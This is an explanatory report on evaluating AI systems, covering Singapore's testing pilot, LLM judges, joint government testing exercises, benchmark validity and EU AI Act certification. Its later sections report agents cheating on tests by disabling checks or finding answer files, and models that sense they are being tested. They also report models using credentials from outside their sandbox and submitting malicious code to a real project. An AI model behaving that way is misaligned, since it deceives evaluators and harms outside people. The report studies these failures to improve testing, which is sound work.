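| Wrong | Wrong | It misread the report, and perhaps the guideline too |

IMDA distinguishes *output testing*, which checks the final answer, from *component testing*, which checks the steps that led to it. It recommends component testing even when the outputs look satisfactory, especially if mistakes could be serious.

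For applications that search documents, testers should examine the search separately from the writing. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and in 16 of those cases the search didn't find the right document. Better instructions for writing answers will fix at most four of the mistakes. Testers can also remove one component, such as a filter, and measure how much worse the application performs.

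Knowing an application's intermediate steps also helps attackers, so testers who know them can run a tougher security test. The testing firm Advai knew how the stages of CheckMate, a scam-checking service, passed information to one another, and used this to refine its attacks. But component testing takes more work and requires access to the components. In four of the 17 cases, testers struggled because the application didn't keep detailed enough records of its intermediate steps.

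### Getting an LLM judge to agree with people

The LLM judges that graded AskMax's replies can make mistakes, so testers have to evaluate the judges too. The pilot's participants described four main steps for doing this.

The first is a rubric, a written description of a good answer. Shahul E.S., a co-founder of the testing company Ragas, advises teams to grade only one to three qualities, and to use pass or fail where the boundary is clear. Human experts then grade a sample of answers, called a calibration set, and give a reason for each grade. Next, the testers compare the judge's grades with the experts' and revise the judge's instructions. Guardrails AI went through three or four rounds of this for AskMax. Finally, people review the hard cases and a sample of the rest.

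Testers should set aside some of the experts' grades when revising the judge's instructions. If they revise the instructions until the judge agrees with the experts on 50 particular answers, the agreement on those 50 will overstate how well the judge does on new ones.

Simple agreement can also be misleading when most answers are good. Suppose a person and a judge grade the same 100 answers. Each flags ten as bad, but only five answers are on both lists.

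| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Person passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, which sounds impressive. But a judge that passed everything would also agree with the person 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

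If both graders flagged 10% of answers at random, they would both flag an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

In this example, the overall failure rate is 10% whether the person or the judge scores the answers. The judge's total would be accurate enough for a summary, but a developer who used its list of bad answers would miss half of the real problems and waste time on five good answers.

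The total can also be wrong if bad answers become rarer. This judge catches half of the bad answers and flags about 5.6% of the good ones. If only 1% of answers were bad, it would report a failure rate of 6%, six times the true figure. Agreement would rise to 94%, while kappa would fall to about 0.13. Testers should therefore report the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as kappa, as they would for a human overseer.

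To estimate the hit rate precisely, they also need many bad answers in the calibration set. If two experts often disagree, the judge can't consistently agree with both.

In its account of AskMax, the foundation says that reviewers checked a sample of the judges' decisions but doesn't report how often the two agreed. Verify AI went further than most by using statistical models to check its judge.

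### Known weaknesses of LLM judges

IMDA warned in January 2026 that LLM judges may prefer longer answers, give different grades when they repeat a task, and miss subtle meanings. Leigh Bates, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, adds in the pilot's report that a judge depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. It may also favour an application built on the same model or a related one, although Bates says PwC had not seen this in its own tests. These are warnings from people with practical experience, and they don't come with measurements of how large each bias is. Testers can check their own judge fairly easily:

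| Possible weakness | A simple check |
|---|---|
| Prefers long answers | Add harmless padding to some answers and see if their grades rise |
| Changes its mind | Grade the same answers several times |
| Favours related models | Use a second judge from another developer |
| Depends on the wording of the rubric | Rewrite the rubric without changing its meaning |
| Misses sarcasm or local insults | Include examples written by people who know the culture |

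Sometimes it is best to avoid an LLM judge. The hospital could check polyp counts with a short program because it had the application list its facts in a fixed format. But such a program can't judge whether an email to a client sounds rude, so a person or a model still has to judge open-ended writing.

### The Starter Kit

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into its voluntary Starter Kit. The 2025 draft covered four risks. IMDA then consulted more than 60 companies and added bias as a risk in version 1.0, which it published in January 2026.

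| Risk | Main questions for the test |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Are answers correct, and does the application decline questions outside its subject? |
| Bias in decisions | Do results differ between groups, or change when only a name or similar detail changes? |
| Undesirable content | How often, and how easily, does harmful content appear? |
| Data leakage | Which private information can users extract, and how easily? |
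| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Do attacks work, including instructions hidden in a web page or document? |

For harmful content and data leakage, the kit also tests whether the application is too cautious with harmless requests.

An organisation first decides which of the five risks could cause serious harm in its case. It then sets thresholds, tests the outputs, looks at components where necessary, and examines the failures before deciding whether to launch.

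### Setting a threshold

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a customer-service chatbot. It recommends *hard gates* for the worst failures. If an application produces illegal content or dangerous advice about self-harm in response to a known test prompt, its developer must fix the problem and test again until no failures remain.

For less serious risks, the organisation can compare the application with a person who does the same job, a similar product, the underlying model or its own previous version. Each comparison has drawbacks. Similar products may all be bad, and few employers have measured how often their staff make mistakes. Comparing the application with its previous version is easy and prevents decline, but it can't show that the first version was good enough.

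Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses both methods. It has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe, so an application could fail 80 prompts and still pass. But a single failure on something serious, such as harmful specialist advice, requires an investigation regardless of the overall score.

Some thresholds also depend on local judgement. In the pilot's test of a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, which answers were acceptable depended on the country's cultural norms and legal precedents (AI Verify Foundation, *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX*, 2025). Without a comparison, the testers also found it hard to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded.

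IMDA tells organisations to set thresholds before testing but lets them change the thresholds afterwards. They may raise a threshold if failures are worse than expected, or lower it if another safeguard would catch the failures. These adjustments are sensible, but a company under pressure to launch could also lower a threshold simply because its application missed it. IMDA requires evidence and a written record of the change. Publishing the original threshold next to the new one would be a stronger protection.

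### How many test cases?

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for high-risk uses. These numbers are practical for a small company, but finding no failures in so few prompts is weak evidence that failures are rare. The table assumes the prompts are a random sample of real use.

| Prompts, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1% |
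|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% |

The kit is wrong about very rare failures. It says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, a figure that first appeared in an article by Guardrails AI's co-founder in the pilot's report. In fact, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. The correct number is about nine times larger:

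n = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

This supports IMDA's broader point that random testing is impractical for finding very rare failures. Red-teaming finds them faster by targeting inputs likely to cause them, although it can't estimate how often they occur in normal use.

### When to test again

An organisation should repeat the original tests after any significant change, such as a new model, feature or set of instructions. IMDA warns that fixing one type of failure can cause another, so after changing the instructions the developer should rerun all the tests, not just the prompts that failed. For routine reviews, a smaller selection is enough. User complaints may reveal subjects that the original tests left out, and testers should then add questions about them.

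The kit doesn't specify how often to carry out routine reviews, because a chatbot that quotes changing medical guidance needs them more often than one that explains a museum's history.

### What the sandbox has added

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the pilot and the sandbox had covered 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The 13 new cases include a chatbot that gives clinical guidance to junior doctors, a voice-based trainer for medical students, and a chatbot that offers children early emotional support. One bank's chatbot had to handle Thai, English, a mixture of both, and Thai written in Roman letters.

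The newer cases also include more AI agents, whereas only three of the pilot's applications had used agents to organise their work. In October 2026, IMDA published a separate Starter Kit for agents. It covers which tools an agent uses, which data it accesses and what it decides (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

Singapore is also trying to make testing more consistent. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarks and red-teaming that builds on the Starter Kit and the sandbox (IMDA and EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The next month it announced a programme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation means a firm has shown it can test for particular risks. It doesn't guarantee that the systems the firm tests are safe, according to AI Verify Foundation's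 *AI Tester Accreditation*. A hospital could reasonably use accreditation to choose a tester, but a patient shouldn't take it as proof that the hospital's software is safe.

### What outsiders can't find out

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation deliberately didn't ask for the pilot's test results. They wanted to learn how organisations saw their risks, how testers designed the tests and what went wrong. Some testers also worried about revealing their methods or how the applications worked internally. Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which might not have volunteered if a bad score could become public.

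IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keeps the same rule, asking participants to publish their methods, their difficulties and how they distinguished good results from bad, but not the results themselves. Regulators can observe only if the participant agrees, and the programme doesn't certify anything.

These rules suit a programme for learning how to test, but they make it much less useful to a traveller or patient who wants to know whether an application works. Neither New York's approach nor Singapore's gives an outsider enough information to judge the product, because New York's employers must publish their results but don't have to meet a threshold, and Singapore's participants explain their tests but don't say how the applications scored.

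Letting participants choose their own risks has a similar drawback, because a company may care most about the failures that would embarrass it. The approach is still often reasonable, since a bank knows more than a testing firm about how its staff will use a chatbot, and no pilot could test everything. But although only five applications had a bias test, this doesn't show that bias was unimportant in the other 12. The 30 cases also aren't a representative sample of AI in use, because the participants volunteered and the sandbox favours applications that would teach the organisers something new.

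The organisers could publish more without identifying the applications. They could report how many met the thresholds their owners had set beforehand. They could also ask two firms to test the same application for the same risk and publish only how closely the results agreed. Participants wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result for the same system. The airport's two testers mostly looked for different problems, so their work can't show how close the industry is to that goal.

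## Joint tests by government institutes: do evaluations measure what they claim?

Before Singapore's pilot began, a group of government institutes had tried to get matching results from different testers of the same language model and found it surprisingly hard. The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. The network has published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no later one.

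| Exercise | Lead institutes | Models tested | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, cybersecurity |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Two unnamed models in each part | AI agents |

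The institutes wanted to compare methods, not to decide whether any model was safe.

### One maths test, three scores

In the pilot, all three lead institutes gave Meta's Llama-3.1 405B the GSM8K maths problems. Each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

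The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number from the text in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. About six in ten of Singapore's original errors therefore came from the test, not from the model's maths. A buyer who required 95% would have rejected the model on the first result and accepted it on the second.

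The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test scored by how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7.

The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, although their error margins were only 0.4 and 0.3 points. These margins account for chance variation under one method but not for the effect of a different prompt, so a reader who saw either score alone would think it far more precise than it was.

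None of the three scores is wrong. The American score is better evidence of what the model can do when experts write its instructions, and the British score is better evidence of how it performs when little effort goes into them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now advises evaluators to grade all outputs the same way but allows them to adapt prompts to each model if they want to measure its best performance. Evaluators then have to tell readers what the score measures.

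### Grading in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work outside English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and copyright. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. An LLM judge graded the answers, and then speakers of each language graded them too.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers and the automated judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The most common reason for disagreement was that a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewers thought the detail amounted to encouragement.

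The human grades were not a perfect standard either. Some reviewers changed their minds when they reread the same answer. They also seem to have been able to see the judge's grades, since the institutes moved these to a separate sheet in the next exercise to avoid influencing reviewers. If the reviewers deferred to the judge, the true rate of disagreement was higher than measured.

Translation created a different problem. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement. The Canadian team was grading for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired, so a helpful answer broke no law and the prompt, though accurately translated, no longer measured respect for copyright.

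### Unsafe agents and incompetent ones

For the third exercise, Singapore gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file of social media posts, one of which included a password. A safe agent would leave that post out or ask the user about it.

The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report. These look like safety scores, but the pass rules mix safety with skill:

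| What the agent does | Result | What it may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to operate its tools in a harmless task | Fail | Lack of skill |
| Takes a malicious instruction hidden in a web page for ordinary text and ignores it | Pass | Lack of skill |
| Starts a harmful task but can't finish it | Fail | Willingness to do harm |
| Refuses a harmful task | Pass | Safety |

In English, the agents failed roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Lack of skill therefore lowered their scores in some cases and raised them in others. Canada's institute found that in Farsi, agents that agreed to a harmful task often completed only part of it because they struggled with the translated tools. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A single pass rate would hide this, and Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for each type of scenario.

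Depending on the language, one LLM judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Part of the problem was that nobody had settled what counted as safe, and reviewers differed, for example, over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A better judge can't resolve that until people agree on the rule. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) later ran a joint test with its Korean counterpart to examine more closely data leaks in everyday tasks and why graders disagree about them.

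### Which settings mattered

The cybersecurity part of the third exercise examined one setting at a time. The British, Australian and EU institutes tested two models, E and F, on 119 puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle.

Doubling the amount of text a model could use produced almost no extra successes. Extra reasoning instructions lowered Model E's score on the easier benchmark from 67.5% to about 62%, but across all the runs the choice of prompt had no statistically significant effect. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on that benchmark by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive. (The closing summary of the institutes' report names the wrong model here, contradicting the report's detailed figures.) The choice of benchmark mattered most, because both models solved more than half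 of one set and only about a tenth of the other.

Small differences in method can thus have a large effect, as the pilot found, but only some do, and an evaluator has to try them to find out which.

The institutes also found faults in the test that the scores alone would not have revealed. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on the easier benchmark and 13% of Model E's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, so most of these attempts might have failed anyway. But if all of them had succeeded, Model F's score would have risen from about 57% to 74% and overtaken Model E's, at about 72%.

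### How to check a test

These exercises suggest a procedure for validating an evaluation before anyone relies on it.

1. *Repeat the run.* On the easier cybersecurity benchmark, Model E solved 49% of the puzzles in some attempts and failed them in others, and for Model F the figure was 57%. Repetition reduced the uncertainty up to about five attempts and did little after that. Evaluators should also decide what counts as success. A model that solves a puzzle 30% of the time on each try has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten, which matters for an attacker who can keep trying but is little comfort to a customer who asks once.
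2. *Bring in a second team.* The second team should at first work from the written method with its own code. The institutes adopted common software for cybersecurity after the pilot and International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time. But two teams that run the same faulty program will agree with each other and both be wrong.
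3. *Vary the prompts and settings*, and publish the range of scores.
4. *Have people check the automatic grades* without seeing them first, in every language the test covers.
5. *Look for contamination.*
6. *Compare the results with behaviour in use.* If the council's chatbot got 4% of its test questions wrong, advisers could grade 400 real conversations a month after launch. An error rate of 10% would mean that the test had been too easy or too tidy.

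The joint exercises carried out parts of the first four steps. They used public benchmarks and simulated tools, so they are weak evidence about the last two steps.

If an evaluator tries 50 prompts and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. The network's guidance, published in July 2026, recommends using two to five questions for first experiments, around 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the final score. This protects against self-deception but makes the score less precise. If the council kept 100 of its 400 questions for the final score, the confidence interval would be about 7.7 percentage points wide instead of 3.8. The guidance acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentages. A small organisation would often do better to fix its prompt early and keep more questions for the final score.

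The second step depends on who has the means to do it. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Canada translated and graded, but the published record doesn't show either of them running a model in any exercise. The judges in the agent tests were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member. The people best able to notice a bad test in those languages had little control over it. The record doesn't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

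### Contamination and cheating

Evaluators usually can't search a company's training data for test questions, but they can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. If a model gets 90% of 400 published questions right and 82% of 400 new ones, the gap is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But the new questions may be harder. Giving both sets to people, or to a model whose training ended before the old ones were published, would help show whether they are.

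Keeping the questions secret from the start is easier. NIST released a draft on benchmark testing in January 2026, and in July it began a voluntary programme that runs models on hidden test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says the agency warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets.

Agents can get the answers during the test by searching online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. They may also disable a check that their work would fail. NIST calls this cheating because it raises the score without improving the skill under test. The final score looks normal in such cases. NIST advises evaluators to read the transcripts, with help from AI tools.

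### What the official guidance leaves out

NIST's draft, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and deals mainly with their capabilities. The network's document builds on that draft and is even narrower. It is a good manual for running an existing test of what a model *can* do. It excludes the subjects that a safety decision is most likely to depend on: tests of how a model *tends* to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, studies of whether it helps people do harm, and most of the problems specific to agents.

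The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results or which steps to drop when money is short. An evaluator could follow every page and still not know whether 96% is enough, which is what the council, the hospital and the regulator all need to know. France's institute has since suggested starting from the decision the test will inform and asking which result would change it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible, except details that could help attackers or contaminate the test. The network plans to work on agents next.

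### A review of 445 benchmarks

The faults in the joint exercises are common in published research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the evidence linking its scores to that claim.

Many benchmarks claimed to measure something, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that has no agreed definition. Almost half of the definitions given in the papers were contested. About a quarter of the benchmarks used conveniently available data, often from existing tests or human exams, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exams that forbid calculators use easy numbers, so they may not reveal a model's mistakes with awkward ones. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to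 compare models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else along with it, and choose tasks that represent it. They should acknowledge the limits of reused data and prepare for contamination. Once they have results, they should use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and explain why the score supports their claim. The agent tests in the third exercise did not follow the second recommendation, because they counted a broken tool as unsafe behaviour.

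The review judged benchmarks by what researchers wrote about them, which may not reflect how well the benchmarks predict real performance. The 16% figure is still hard to excuse, because error bars take almost no effort to add. NIST has also shown with results from 22 models that better statistical methods can often estimate the uncertainty more precisely from the same data.

### Safety tests that measure capability

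A safety benchmark may also measure general ability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests so that the total best separated the models. It then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed that capability score.

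Scores on several safety tests closely followed the models' general capability. The correlation for TruthfulQA, which the Vector Institute's framework uses as its main test of factual accuracy, was about 0.8, where 1 means the two scores move exactly together. Scores on tests of social bias were much less closely correlated with capability, and more capable models did worse on tests of hazardous knowledge. The choice of formula also mattered. The Brier score, which rewards both accuracy and confidence that matches accuracy, improved with capability, while a pure measure of calibration error mostly did not. The third joint exercise shows a hint of the same pattern, because larger models generally passed more of Korea's safety tests than smaller ones from the same family, with one exception.

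A safety test that correlates with capability can still be useful. True answers benefit users whether the developer worked on truthfulness or just built a bigger model. The test becomes misleading when a developer presents a higher score as the result of its safety work, or assumes that other kinds of safety have improved too. The remedy is to compare a model with others of similar capability. If a new model scores 70% for truthfulness and similar models average 75%, it is behind them, even if last year's model scored 60%.

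### Models that suspect a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Similarly, when a driver slows down for a visible speed camera, the reading is accurate but doesn't show how fast the driver usually goes.

The third joint exercise recorded a few early examples of evaluation awareness. In English, at least two of one agent's responses and five of the other's showed awareness that the setting was a simulation. One agent created a false identity and filled in a government form, then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction, and here it may have made the agent look worse than it would have been in real use, because it treated the task as having no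 real consequences.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has since become much more common. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

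The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5. The drop could reflect a large improvement in conduct, but it could also be partly because Mythos 5.2 is better at spotting tests. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the two percentages alone.

A hypothetical example shows how far a test could understate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases where it suspects a test and 10% of those where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 5% of real ones, it will misbehave in about 0.5% of test cases and 9.5% of real ones. The 4% of test cases where it isn't suspicious are too few to reveal much. A test of 1,000 cases would include 40 of them, and even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the 95% upper bound on its rate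 of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test would be about 7%.

But the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test. A model can say that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. In its guidance, the network tells evaluators to report any suspicion that a model voices, and warns that a model can suspect a test without saying so. Interpretability tools might one day detect unspoken suspicion, but their record so far in finding the causes of a model's behaviour is too weak to rely on.

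Comparing cases in which a model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't is a useful start, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Extreme scenarios probably arouse more suspicion and offer more temptation. Evaluators can get stronger evidence by running the same scenario many times, changing only the signs that it is a test, and comparing how the model acts.

The UK institute had a reason to try something similar after an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of its tests. The institute says no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it is poor evidence of what ordinary users would see. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replays of the scenario. In some, the institute told the model that the target was a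 real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful.

This counts against the most reassuring explanation, that the model attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary, though it may not have believed what the institute told it. The replays also show the danger of judging a model by its answers to questions about right and wrong. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test of such questions, even though the judgement it expressed did not govern its conduct.

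Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. To find out how much of the improvement is real, evaluators would need scenarios that the models can't tell from ordinary work, or records of what the models do in real use.

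## Certification: the EU AI Act and proposals for independent labels

The European Union intends to make assessment a condition of selling some AI systems, even though today's tests are imperfect. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Commission presents the law as a way to ensure Europeans can trust AI.

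### From design to CE marking

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the company the provider and an employer that uses the software the deployer. Once the rules apply, the provider will have to take five steps:

1. It designs and tests the software to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.
2. It writes technical documentation showing how the software meets them.
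3. It completes a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the requirements.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, registers the software and adds the CE marking, the same two letters that appear on toys and toasters.
5. It monitors the software after sale and reports serious incidents.

AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the original law, defines the CE marking as one by which "a provider indicates" that its system conforms. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and lending, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment. It checks its own quality management, documentation and development process without needing outside approval.

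Outside assessors, called *notified bodies*, mainly assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products that already need an outside check under older safety laws, as many medical devices do. A provider that has fully applied the official standards may assess its biometric system itself. A notified body reviews the documentation and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Its identification number then appears beside the CE marking. If there is no number, the provider assessed its own product.

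Self-assessment has some value because authorities can demand the documentation and fine providers that break the rules. But New York's hiring law shows that a duty to audit achieves little when hardly anyone checks compliance.

An update requires a new assessment only if the provider didn't plan for it in the first one and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A provider could therefore avoid repeated assessments for nightly retraining by describing it in advance. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool is harder to classify. Experiments with swapped names found opposite racial biases in successive models from one company, so such a replacement could easily affect compliance, and the provider is the first to judge whether it does.

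### Seven articles and almost no numbers

Articles 9 to 15 cover most of the properties in the NIST and European lists, but leave the tests and thresholds open.

| Article | Property | Main duty | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Safety | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | The metrics, the thresholds and how much risk may remain |
| 10 | Fairness and data quality | Use representative data and look for bias | The fairness measure, and how representative is enough |
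| 11 | Transparency to regulators | Document the evidence of compliance | How strong the evidence must be |
| 12 | Traceability | Log events automatically | Most of what the logs must contain |
| 13 | Transparency to deployers, and some interpretability | State the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | How well deployers must be able to interpret the output |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | How many errors an overseer must catch |
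| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate level" of each | The level and the tests |

Article 9 comes closest to a complete evaluation framework. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The council with the benefits chatbot did the same when it chose 95% before seeing any results. But the provider picks the thresholds, so a regulator could object that one is too low but would have no official figure to cite.

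Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy and the metric they used. An employer can use these figures to compare two hiring tools only if the companies tested them on similar groups of applicants. Suppose both companies declare 90% accuracy, but half of the applicants in the first company's test were qualified and only a tenth in the second's. The second tool could have scored 90% by rejecting everyone.

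The most definite numerical requirement in these articles applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

The numbers are missing for a good reason. Each use needs its own thresholds, and a parliament would struggle to revise hundreds of them as the technology changed. Since 1985, EU product laws have therefore set general requirements and left the technical details to standards.

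### The standards are late

Regulators presume that a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* meets the part of the law the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

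Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national bodies and procedures for assessment. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
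|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a company can sell hiring software in Europe without a conformity assessment under the Act. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment delaying this requirement mostly bought time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change that. Supporters of the requirements could also object to the delay, since applicants and borrowers have to wait longer for protection. But enforcing the rules in 2026 would have required companies to prove compliance without an agreed way to do so.

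Only one of the requested standards had been published by October 2026. It covers a provider's quality management system, including its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Good procedures are useful, but a company can follow them and still build inaccurate software. The standards meant to explain how to test the software were still in development.

The European Commission has said it will judge the finished standards on whether their wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and whether their tests are reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for the Act's quality management requirement, but rejected it because its aim and its definition of "risk" differ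 from the Act's. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't by itself show that a company complies with the Act.

Reproducible tests will be hard to write, as the government institutes found when they got different scores on the same maths test. A standard that specifies a benchmark but not settings such as the limit on answer length would allow the same disagreement. The Commission's ban on arbitrary choices is also hard to combine with thresholds that suit each use. A standard could specify how to choose a threshold, but two providers might still choose different ones.

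### Who writes the standards

Standards bodies are private organisations, and much of their work is confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained in July 2025 that the public couldn't find out who was writing rules with legal effect. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it couldn't see the experts' employers either, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also thought industry's active role was reasonable, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

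Both sides could be right. Company experts could be a minority of the members and still do most of the drafting if their employers pay them to attend every meeting. Outsiders can't check this without knowing who the experts work for.

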